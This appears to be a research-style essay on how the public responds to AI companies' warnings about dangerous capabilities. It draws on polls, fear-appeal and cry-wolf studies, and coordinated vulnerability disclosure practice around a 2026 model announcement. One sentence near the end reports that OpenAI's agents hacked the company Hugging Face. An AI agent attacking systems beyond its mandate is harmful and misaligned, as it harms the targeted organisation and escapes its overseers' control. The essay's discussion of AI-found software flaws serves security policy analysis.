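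The interviewee who had stopped paying attention blamed the constant warnings. This is some evidence that warnings can wear people out, but people are often wrong about why they behave as they do, and the researchers had no comparison group that had received fewer warnings. The other complaints NIST quotes are about forgotten PINs, too many passwords and locked accounts. Theofanos says people who once had one password at work now have to remember 25 or 30.

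In protection motivation theory, those complaints concern response cost, not fear. The researchers suggest reducing it by asking users to make fewer security decisions, making the right choice simple, and designing systems consistently. If they are right about the cause, a less frightening warning that still asks people to do ten things would be just as tiring.

### Digital resignation and privacy cynicism

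Privacy researchers describe a similar fatalism. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) use "digital resignation" to describe people who want to control the information companies hold about them but feel unable to. A related term, "privacy cynicism", describes people who also mistrust the companies and conclude that protecting their privacy is pointless.

People who are resigned in this sense still care about their privacy, even if they look careless. Someone who clicks "accept" on every privacy notice might protect her data if she saw a way to do it. Draper and Turow consider resignation a rational response to corporate surveillance and argue that companies' routine practices encourage the feeling of helplessness.

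They offer a theoretical framework and do not test whether any particular practice makes people resigned. But if they are right, AI companies may cause helplessness for reasons that have little to do with frightening language. If a company announces a weakness and gives people no way to find out whether it affects them, a calmer tone will not give them more control.

### Fatalism or a fair assessment?

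Suppose five customers of the same bank hear that AI has found weaknesses in some unnamed encryption methods. All five rightly believe they cannot fix their bank's encryption, but only the last one in the table is a fatalist.

| What else the customer thinks | What the customer does | Is this fatalism? |
|---|---|---|
| Updates will protect my own phone | Turns on automatic updates | No, she has taken the step open to her |
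| The bank's engineers will deal with it | Nothing new, as his phone already updates itself | No, he is relying on people who can fix it |
| The bank will act only if the law requires it | Votes for a candidate who wants a deadline | No, she is acting through politics |
| This has nothing to do with me | Ignores the updates | No, he sees no danger |
| Criminals will get in whatever anyone does | Ignores the updates | Yes |

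Relying on the bank can still be a mistake, because the bank may be slow, or the customer may own an old phone that no longer receives updates and that only he can replace. He needs to know which precautions he has to take himself, while the fatalist (the customer in the last row) needs a reason to believe that updates help.

Polls rarely include enough questions to tell these people apart. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 57% of Americans said they had little or no control over the use of AI in their lives, and about six in ten wanted more control. Some of the 57% may be resigned in Draper and Turow's sense, but many may simply have given an accurate answer, since few people can decide whether their employer or insurer uses AI.

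Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 American adults in March, found that 56% were at least somewhat confident that they could tell a genuine video or recording from an AI fake, while 42% were not. This suggests that most people did not feel helpless against fakes. Some of their confidence may be misplaced, because 28% of all respondents had shared a video that they later learned was AI-generated.

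The same poll suggests that many people expect AI to threaten other people's jobs but not their own. Although 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Those who weren't concerned may have good reasons to think their jobs are safe, and people who don't expect to be harmed are not being fatalistic.

### Wanting the government to act

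Most Americans also want more regulation of AI. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 80% were concerned about AI, and 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate it, up from 69% in April 2025. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adults about a week later and found that 75% wanted more regulation. When people could choose several words for their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 23% "scared" and 14% "overwhelmed".

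This much support for regulation would be surprising if fear of AI mostly made people fatalistic. But telling a pollster that the government should do more takes little effort, and some people may want regulation without expecting it to happen or to work. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an American survey, found that trust in the government's power to regulate was important for people's views on regulation, which is some evidence that some supporters do expect it to work.

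Both polls ended before the Mythos announcement on 7 April, so they cannot show its effect. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, surveyed 1,505 American adults in mid-May, about five weeks after the announcement. Among people who used AI chatbots, 23% said they always or very often felt empowered when they thought about AI, compared with 13% who felt anxious and 5% who felt useless. People were more pessimistic about others, with 55% not confident that their fellow humans would keep their ability to think critically. Nobody had asked the same questions before the announcement, so these answers cannot show whether it changed how people felt.

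Politicians can be fatalistic too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which people from the AI industry often suggested that AI development was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who believed superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." The paper argues that this belief in inevitability affected what senators thought they could do.

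A transcript cannot show whether the industry persuaded Blumenthal or he already held this view. He may also have been right that a pause was unlikely. But the example suggests another way an announcement could encourage fatalism. People may be more discouraged by hearing that everyone will soon have a capability, whatever governments do, than by hearing that it is dangerous.

### Experiments on AI risk messages

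To find out whether alarming messages cause people to give up, researchers have to show the messages to some people and not others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI threatening humanity's existence, another read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none.

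The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second experiment, people who read them thought present harms would have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = .051) and did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

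*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes these results as evidence against the idea that talk of catastrophe distracts individuals from present harms, although it could still distract institutions and funders. The results are weaker evidence about fatalism, because people can be just as worried about fake videos as before and more convinced that nobody can stop them. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development. That would have been more informative about fatalism, but their article reports only the ratings of risk.

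Two other message tests looked at willingness to act. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial from March 2026 in which the British research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. Human extinction motivated people least, scoring 14 out of 100 for willingness to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that messages about existential risk did worst, while those about risks to jobs and children did best.

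Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and policy groups that want to mobilise the public, offer several explanations. One is that reminders of death make people defensive, so they avoid or dismiss the message, which resembles fear control in Witte's model. Another is that people find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own experience. In that case they would ignore the message because it seems remote, without feeling more helpless.

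The rankings don't show which explanation is right, or whether the extinction message made anyone less willing to act than no message would have. A message can rank last and still help a little. The more useful finding for a company with a dangerous model is that people respond better to harms they can connect with their own lives.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) supports this with two experiments in which people worked with an AI system to imagine how a long-term risk might affect them personally. In one experiment, the risk was an attack on satellites, which ordinary people can do little to prevent, just as they can do little about a flaw in their bank's encryption. The exercise made the risk feel closer and shifted attitudes to policy by 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading an expert's story, and by 0.67 compared with writing about something unrelated. The effects were much smaller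 in the other experiment, on science funding (0.16 and 0.10). Evidently, people can feel that a danger is personal without giving up on it, even when the solution depends on others.

A public talk at Harvard on the risk of human extinction from AI had similar results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded development rose from 50% to 70%. People also gave the problem a higher priority, and 96% of those who answered afterwards thought it should be a global priority. If the talk had made them fatalistic, they might have lost interest in acting on the risk. But people who go to such a talk are probably interested already, and there was no comparison group.

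Most of these studies measured attitudes or stated willingness, which may not reliably predict action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants talked with a chatbot and could then sign a real petition with their name and e-mail address. The researchers found no correlation between the chatbots' effects on attitudes and their effects on signing. An alarming message could therefore increase support for regulation without getting anyone to act, or the reverse.

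### The climate trial

Climate researchers have run a much larger test that asked participants for some real effort. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 exercises or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One exercise, a "doom and gloom" message, told people that climate change was happening faster than scientists had thought and that terrible things could happen within a young adult's lifetime.

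Afterwards, participants said how much they believed in climate change, how much they supported policies against it, and whether they would share on social media a fact about cutting emissions. They could then do a tedious task to have real trees planted. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree for each page completed, up to eight pages.

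The gloomy message increased willingness to share the fact by 12.1%, more than any other exercise did. But people who read the message planted fewer trees than the control group. None of the 11 exercises increased tree planting, and several reduced it.

One would expect this result if alarm makes people talk more and do less. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that some messages may have made the problem seem so overwhelming that planting a tree felt futile. They connect this with *learned helplessness*, the idea that people stop trying once they believe their efforts make no difference. They do not treat this explanation as established, because the exercises that reduced planting also took the longest, and people who had already spent several minutes on one may have just wanted to finish the survey.

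The time explanation is more plausible because exercises without a message of doom also reduced planting. In one, people read a leaflet inviting them to work together, then answered 15 questions about it. In another, they wrote a letter about what they had done for the planet, addressed to a child of today to read as an adult. But some of the negative effects remained when the researchers adjusted for the time each exercise took, so time may not explain everything.

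The researchers also asked readers of the gloomy message, before and after they read it, how helpless they felt. If those whose helplessness rose most planted the fewest trees, that would support the fatalism explanation but not prove it.

The gloomy message also reduced support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change or were unsure about it. Fatalism probably doesn't explain this, since people who doubt a danger have little reason to feel doomed by it. They may have thought the message was exaggerated. An AI company's warning could similarly put off readers who already suspect that AI companies exaggerate.

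Some of the researchers say in Scientific American that people can turn the hopelessness caused by messages of doom into meaningful change, but that communicators must use such messages wisely. The same article mentions the climate scientist Michael Mann, who has warned that "doomerism" can demoralise the public.

Mann also worked on a later American trial, reported in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned 7,624 adults to one of 17 exercises or a control group. In one exercise, people imagined themselves living through a bad future that could result from failing to deal with climate change. They became more afraid and angry, and their intentions to act increased more than those of any other group.

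The two trials are compatible because Sinclair and colleagues measured intentions, while Vlasceanu and colleagues counted completed pages of work. The exercises also differed. Sinclair and colleagues had people imagine a future that could still be prevented, which may have kept participants from feeling that it was too late.

One of their results casts doubt on the usual advice to tell people that their actions work. Telling people how much various actions reduce emissions convinced them that those actions had more impact, but did not increase their intentions to take them. The exercise about a bad future increased intentions without convincing people that the actions had more impact. Believing that an action would help if many people took it may not be enough to make someone take it. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds*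 (2026) describes another test of 17 messages, on 31,324 Americans, in which positive messages did most to encourage collective action. It is still unclear whether hope or fear works better, and the answer may depend on the action.

The evidence that a single alarming announcement makes people fatalistic is therefore weak. The strongest evidence is the drop in tree planting, much of which may be due to tiredness. But these experiments exposed people to a message for only a few minutes, whereas the weary computer users in the NIST interviews described demands that had built up over years. A long series of warnings that offer people few ways to act could well make them fatalistic even if one warning does not. Researchers would have to follow the same people through several announcements to find out.

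## Evidence on distrust: commercial motives, false alarms and opinion polls

People may ignore an AI company's warning because they think the company is lying or mistaken, not because they feel helpless. They may decide this as soon as they hear the warning, because it sounds like an advertisement, or months later, because the danger never seemed to arrive.

### When a warning sounds like a sales pitch

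In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued that people learn over a lifetime how others try to influence them. They judge a message by what they know about its subject, whoever is behind it, and persuasion tactics. Once they recognise a tactic, the message means something different to them. For example, a shopper may be pleased that a sales assistant admires her coat until she remembers that he earns commission.

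Friestad and Wright did not claim that people reject everything they recognise as persuasion, since a shopper who notices a sales tactic may still need the product. But when a company withholds a capability, readers know little about it, so they have to rely on what they know about the company and about marketing. Most people have seen companies use the tactic of offering a product only to selected customers. Critics who called the Mythos announcement publicity in effect pointed out this tactic to readers who might have missed it.

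Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani tested part of the model in 2000 by asking people to judge a salesperson who flattered a customer. When the sales motive was obvious, people doubted the salesperson's sincerity. When it was less obvious, distracted people were less likely to think of it. Anthropic's main announcement included the AI model's prices, so careful readers could easily see a commercial motive, but someone skimming headlines might not consider one.

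People also tend to believe speakers who argue against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was far more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts than when he argued for weaker ones. A company that calls its own AI model dangerous is only partly arguing against its interests, because customers would pay for the same ability to find software flaws that makes the model dangerous.

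### What it costs to hold a product back

A company that withholds a product gives up sales, which may be a better reason to believe its warning. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 when a sacrifice like this is informative. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but a hard qualification is good evidence of ability if less able people would find it too much trouble to get. The sacrifice has to be greater for people who are faking, or everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

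For an AI company, the question is whether withholding a harmless model would pay. Any company that withholds a model loses sales and gains publicity. A company whose model really is dangerous also avoids the lawsuits, regulation and damage to its reputation that might follow a release. Withholding is therefore informative when

value of publicity < lost sales < value of publicity + value of harm avoided

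Suppose that delaying a model's release costs a company $90 million in profits but brings publicity worth $40 million. If the model is dangerous, keeping it private also avoids $100 million of harm to the company. A company with a harmless model would lose $50 million by pretending it was dangerous, while one with a dangerous model would gain $50 million by holding it back. Now suppose that selected customers pay $60 million for early access. The delay then costs only $30 million, and the company with the harmless model gains $10 million by pretending. Since both companies would now profit from the announcement, outsiders can't use it to tell whether the model is dangerous.

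These figures are invented, and nobody outside Anthropic knows the real ones. But several facts suggest withholding Mythos cost less than it first appeared to. Selected organisations could use the model from the start and would pay for it once their credits ran out. The $100 million in credits presumably cost Anthropic less than that to provide, since prices normally exceed computing costs. A public version followed after nine weeks, so Anthropic delayed most sales instead of losing them. The delay would have cost even less if Anthropic lacked the computers to serve everyone. However, nine weeks is a long time in an industry where a competitor might release something better.

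Withholding the model was therefore weak evidence of danger. The British AI Security Institute's test was stronger evidence, because a company that was bluffing would have risked exposure by letting outsiders try the model. Anthropic and OpenAI's decision to replace their own encryption by mid-2027 is also informative, since hurrying costs money and brings in no customers. But only the extra cost of hurrying counts as evidence, because they would have had to replace the encryption eventually.

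### Distrusting the company and believing the warning

Americans' trust in AI companies was low before Mythos. In the first results of Anthropic's Public Record survey, only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used (Anthropic, 2026). YouGov ran the survey online in November and December 2025 with 51,993 people aged 16 and over, and the national margin of error was 0.6 percentage points. Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate this distrust.

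However, people trusted the companies almost as much as they trusted governments. The figure was 20% for the federal government, 19% for state and local government, 20% for international bodies and 43% for independent experts. An endorsement from a government may therefore add less to a warning's credibility than one from experts whom the company doesn't pay. But people might trust a government to warn them about hackers even if they don't trust it to direct the development of AI.

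Distrust of companies does not necessarily lead people to dismiss their warnings. In September 2026, 74% of the Americans in a Quinnipiac University poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet in a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults that month, only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings about threats to humanity's existence were a marketing stunt (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). About two thirds thought there was at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

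The Politico question comes closest to measuring whether people see a commercial motive. But people who did not call the warnings a stunt did not necessarily believe them. They may have been unsure, or may have thought the leaders were sincere but wrong. The question was also about warnings of human extinction, not warnings that AI can find software flaws. More people might suspect a commercial motive behind the second kind of warning, because a tool that finds flaws has obvious buyers.

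For its *Focus Poll* (2026), the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies quoted Elon Musk's statement that the danger of AI is much greater than the danger of nuclear warheads, and asked people whether they trusted him to manage the risk. The warning made sense to many of them, but a majority did not trust him. Musk was developing AI himself, so agreeing with him about the danger could easily be a reason to trust him less.

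Telling people that others have issued warnings may not be enough to persuade them, though. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes an earlier round of tests in which researchers told people to worry about catastrophic risks because others had warned about them. The researchers judged that this had not made a plausible case for concern. People supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the failure weakened the warning more than it weakened support for the policies. A company that issues a warning but withholds its evidence relies on much the same kind of argument.

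### False alarms

People may respond less to a warning if earlier ones were false. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and have studied it most thoroughly in weather forecasting. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared areas of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. They analysed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and adjusted for other influences on casualties. When an area's ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado there killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more.

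Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, not people taking shelter, so they had to infer that residents had stopped responding to warnings. Places with more false alarms may also differ in ways they did not adjust for. But deaths and injuries are more serious outcomes than those a questionnaire measures, and the result held when they calculated the false-alarm ratio over different areas and periods.

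Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn varied how often false alarms occurred in a laboratory experiment, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. A computer recommended when to salt, and a false alarm was a recommendation to salt on a night that stayed above freezing.

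People made worse decisions when false alarms were very common or very rare. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference to whether they followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing did more to improve both their decisions and how often they followed the advice. Someone told of a 30% chance of frost has less reason to feel deceived by a mild night. When an AI company says only that something "could" happen, people have no comparable way to judge the warning afterwards.

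Other researchers have found little or no cry-wolf effect. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied South Carolina residents who had faced two hurricane evacuations in 1996 and found that the earlier false alarm did not greatly influence later decisions to leave. In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they would protect themselves. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would take shelter.

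Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015), by contrast, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, although they too found that people's impressions of the false alarm ratio did not match the real one. In a regional survey that year, Joseph Ripberger and colleagues examined distrust more directly. People who thought tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning.

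False alarms probably make people somewhat less likely to trust warnings and protect themselves, but people tolerate a surprising number of them. Three out of four tornado warnings are false, yet most people still listen to them. One reason may be that sheltering, like switching on automatic updates, takes only minutes.

An AI company can expect less patience with false alarms than the National Weather Service, which has nothing to sell. AI warnings also usually lack an end date, whereas a tornado warning expires within an hour or so and everybody can then see whether it was right. Nobody can say when a warning about an AI model's abilities became false, so opinions about it may keep changing for years. The warning about GPT-2 is the closest thing to a known false alarm, and in 2026 commentators were still citing it as a reason to doubt the warnings about Mythos.

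### When a warning works and nothing happens

A warning can also look false because people acted on it and prevented the harm, which removes the evidence that prevention was needed. Many people now call this the prevention paradox. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced the term in the early 1980s for something slightly different, a precaution that does a population a lot of good but offers little to each person who takes it.

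Suppose that criminals normally carry out 100 successful attacks a month and that a new AI system would raise this to 300. If the warning leads software makers and their customers to prevent 200 of those attacks, the monthly total is 100, the same as if the AI system had been harmless and everyone had ignored the warning.

The best-known case is the year 2000 problem, when programmers feared that software storing years as two digits would fail at the end of 1999. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, little went wrong, and many people decided that the experts had exaggerated. Programmers replied that the repairs had prevented the failures. Sceptics pointed out that countries that spent much less also had little trouble, though those countries may have benefited from software that others had repaired. An AI announcement would be similarly hard to judge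 afterwards, because people who ignored it would still receive the repaired software through automatic updates.

People tend to wrongly take a lucky escape as a sign of safety. Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin (2011) told some participants about earlier hurricanes that could have done damage but by chance had not. Those participants were less willing to buy flood insurance or evacuate than people who had not heard about them. In later work, the same researchers found that emphasizing how close a disaster had come made people more cautious.

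A company could abuse the prevention paradox by citing it whenever a prediction fails. To show that a warning had worked, it would need evidence other than the absence of disaster. For example, network records might show that criminals' attempts to exploit a flaw failed on repaired machines but succeeded on unrepaired ones. If nobody tried to exploit the flaw, the repairs did not prevent any attacks, though they may still have been sensible.

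### Cyber incidents after Mythos

The available counts of cyber incidents do not distinguish a warning that prevented harm from a false alarm. The research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports no detectable increase in the share who had experienced one.

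A critic could take this as a sign that Anthropic had raised a false alarm, but Anthropic could say that repairs and safeguards had worked. Attackers may also have needed more than three months to make use of the new models. The comparison starts with the launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, two months after the Mythos announcement, so it can't show whether incidents changed between April and June.

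A poll can also miss a moderate rise. If 10% of 1,000 people reported an incident in one poll, about 13% of another 1,000 would have to report one before chance became an unlikely explanation, so incidents could rise by a quarter without pollsters detecting it. People also don't know about every attack that affects them. A patient whose hospital lost her records in an attack may not hear about it for months.

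Asking people whether they have ever experienced an attack would barely reveal a sudden change. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) finds that about nine in ten Americans have encountered at least one cyberattack or digital scam attempt and that 17% have lost money to one. The first figure is already so high that a bad month can hardly raise it. To detect a change, researchers need to ask how often something happened in a recent period, such as the past 30 days.

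Evidence from October suggests the opposite. Reuters surveyed 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance companies, and most had seen a dramatic increase in incidents that month, according to International Business Times' *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Are Overwhelming Security Firms, Leaving Hacking Victims Without Help* (2026). Many reported increases of 30% to 100% over either a year earlier or other months of 2026. On 29 October, the Israeli consultancy Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June.

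This doesn't contradict the Epoch AI and Ipsos polls, because the September poll was taken before October and asked individuals, while the security firms mostly help organisations. Sixteen companies is a small sample, and several of them sell protection against the attacks they described. Sygnia's comparison may also involve few cases, since International Business Times lists only a handful of callers for that day. But a firm has no obvious commercial reason to turn away paying customers, so reports of a shortage of help are more convincing than a percentage in sales material.

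Even if incidents did rise sharply, it is hard to say how much of that was due to AI. An organisation that has heard alarming news may search its systems more carefully and find a breach it would once have missed. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list recent events to support their view that the public is "sleepwalking" through a historic change. The list includes breaches at several technology companies, but also a Microsoft outage and a halt to flights caused by a router upgrade. Failures like the last two happened long before AI could find software flaws.

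If AI did cause the October attacks, the April warning was correct, but too few people acted on it or their precautions were inadequate. False alarms reduce trust in the company that issues them. When people ignore a correct warning, they are the ones harmed, and anyone who had concluded from the quiet summer that Anthropic was exaggerating would have been poorly prepared in October.

### Opinion before and after the announcement

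Many Americans were worried about AI and hacking when few people had heard of Mythos. In Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks*, a poll from the summer of 2025, only 9% of respondents were not concerned about such attacks. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes similar worries about personal information in February 2026.

After the announcement, pollsters asked about the companies' conduct and the speed of development. *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports a September poll by Reuters and Ipsos. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published in October.

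| Source | Dates | People asked | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before 7 April 2026** | | | | |
| Verasight | 30 July to 4 August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Concern about "cyberattacks with AI" | 85% at least somewhat concerned |
| Anthropic | 1 November to 11 December 2025 | 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Whom they trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% trust AI companies |
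| Pew Research Center | 17 to 23 February 2026 | US adults | Whether AI will make their personal information more or less secure | 71% less secure |
| **After 7 April 2026** | | | | |
| International Business Times, on Reuters/Ipsos | September 2026 | US adults | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worried that they have not |
| Quinnipiac University | 24 to 27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% "not so much" or none |
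| Labow, on AP-NORC | 24 to 28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly |

The polls in the upper half cannot show a reaction to Mythos, and those in the lower half have no matching earlier question. Comparing answers to different questions can easily mislead. In late 2025, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, and in September 2026, 24% had some or a lot of trust in the companies' leaders. These figures don't necessarily mean that trust rose, because people may think a company's leader is fairly honest without wanting that leader to decide the future of AI.

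Some of the poll questions also have little to do with whether people believe the companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) includes an interview with a Minnesota truck driver who worries most about losing his job to self-driving vehicles. He said he could do nothing to control AI, which is similar to the powerlessness described in the last section. People with such worries can say that AI is moving too fast without having an opinion on Anthropic's honesty.

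People who report a high level of worry may not give it much weight, either. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only about 2% of voters both thought this and ranked AI among their two most important issues. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI that highly, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did.

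Questions that pollsters asked before and after April are more informative. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Topline Report* (2026) is the best comparison because the centre interviewed the same 1,241 adults twice, between 17 February and 20 March and again between 16 June and 19 July. In the full samples, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so a large increase in pessimism is unlikely. The share who had heard "a great deal" about AI went from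 27% to 23%, which suggests that the announcement did not make the public much more aware of AI.

Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 48.9% to 60.6% over the same months, so the survey could detect a large change in opinion. A change after April need not be due to Mythos, though, since people had other reasons to object to data centres, such as electricity prices.

Concern may have risen later in the year. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll from 18 to 21 September. Reuters and Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI during the year.

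By September, though, events other than Mythos could also have affected public opinion. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. A rise in worry between August and September fits these events better than an announcement from April. If trust also fell, the cause could have been the hack, the resignation or the election campaign.

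Researchers could isolate more of the effect by comparing people interviewed just before an announcement with people interviewed just after it. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) reports a poll that ran from 23 March to 3 April and ended four days before the announcement. Consumer Reports surveyed 4,682 people from 13 March to 10 April, but only the last few days came after the announcement, and the survey covered scams and security habits, not trust in AI companies. People who answer a survey late also tend to differ from those who answer at once, so researchers would have to adjust for that before attributing any difference to Mythos.

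## What the evidence implies for how AI companies announce dangerous capabilities

A company whose AI system has a dangerous capability has to decide whom to tell before deciding what to say. A private report is enough for a software maker to repair a flaw. A public announcement is useful if other people can act on it or if outsiders need it to check what the company is doing.

### Private notice, delayed publication or an immediate statement

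Security researchers have faced this choice for decades. Their usual answer is *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, allows time for a repair and then publishes. The standard handbook is *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated such reports since 1988. CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* cites Carnegie Mellon research finding that society does badly both when finders publish everything immediately and when they tell nobody.

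| | Private notice only | Private notice, then publication by a deadline | Immediate public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Plenty for the maker, none for users | Plenty for the maker, and users usually hear when a fix is ready | Everyone hears at once, often before a fix exists |
| Help to attackers | Least, unless the news leaks | Little before the deadline | Most, especially with technical details |
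| Harm from a leak | High, because nobody has prepared advice for users | Lower, if the company has a statement ready | Little is left to leak |
| Public accountability | None | Outsiders can check dates and details later | Outsiders can check at once, if the company publishes evidence |

Software makers fix flaws faster once the flaws are public. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that publication made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. For example, if publication raised the daily chance of a fix from 1% to 2.5%, the time needed for half of such flaws to be fixed would fall from 69 days to 27. In an earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) estimated that immediate publication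 brought fixes forward by almost 29 days.

Publishing a security flaw also leads attackers to act sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that finders published immediately with flaws they first reported privately. The researchers used 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms, according to their article in LSE Business Review. After immediate publication, attacks began sooner and reached more firms, but they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. The researchers infer that defenders also protected themselves faster. The flaws were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

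Mitra and Ransbotham also found that immediate publication helped attackers more when people were reporting many flaws, perhaps because security staff were already overstretched. That is a reason for caution now that AI systems find flaws by the thousand. The worst case is publishing a working attack before a fix exists. Researchers did this in 2021 with PrintNightmare, a flaw in Microsoft's software, and SC Media reports that organisations around the world had to take emergency measures.

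Complete secrecy also fails, because installing updates takes work and CERT/CC warns that far fewer organisations install a fix if its maker doesn't mention the flaw it repairs. For a flaw in a particular product, the field records therefore support a private report with a deadline, followed by a public notice when the fix is ready.

The right length for the deadline is less clear. CERT/CC allows 45 days, which it considers tough for a large organisation, and it doubts that a shorter limit would help. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the company's limit from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for others, for reports sent from 1 January 2027. If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit is seven days. Anthropic may grant extensions, and it usually waits 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details.

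A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers will soon have AI systems that can find the same flaws. But Anthropic's dashboard, updated on 2 November, shows that the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for only 629 of them (Anthropic, 2026). Many of the reports may have been recent, but if volunteers can't keep up, a 30-day limit could mean publishing flaws that nobody has repaired. Anthropic tries to prevent this by suggesting repairs and agreeing with maintainers on how many reports to send.

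### Whether to hint

A company can also announce that it has found a flaw without describing it. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws, has done this since July 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw, it names the company and product and gives the date when its 90-day deadline expires. Willis (2025) says this notice doesn't give attackers a blueprint. He explains that fixes often reach users late because other companies have to build them into their own products first, and an early notice lets those companies prepare.

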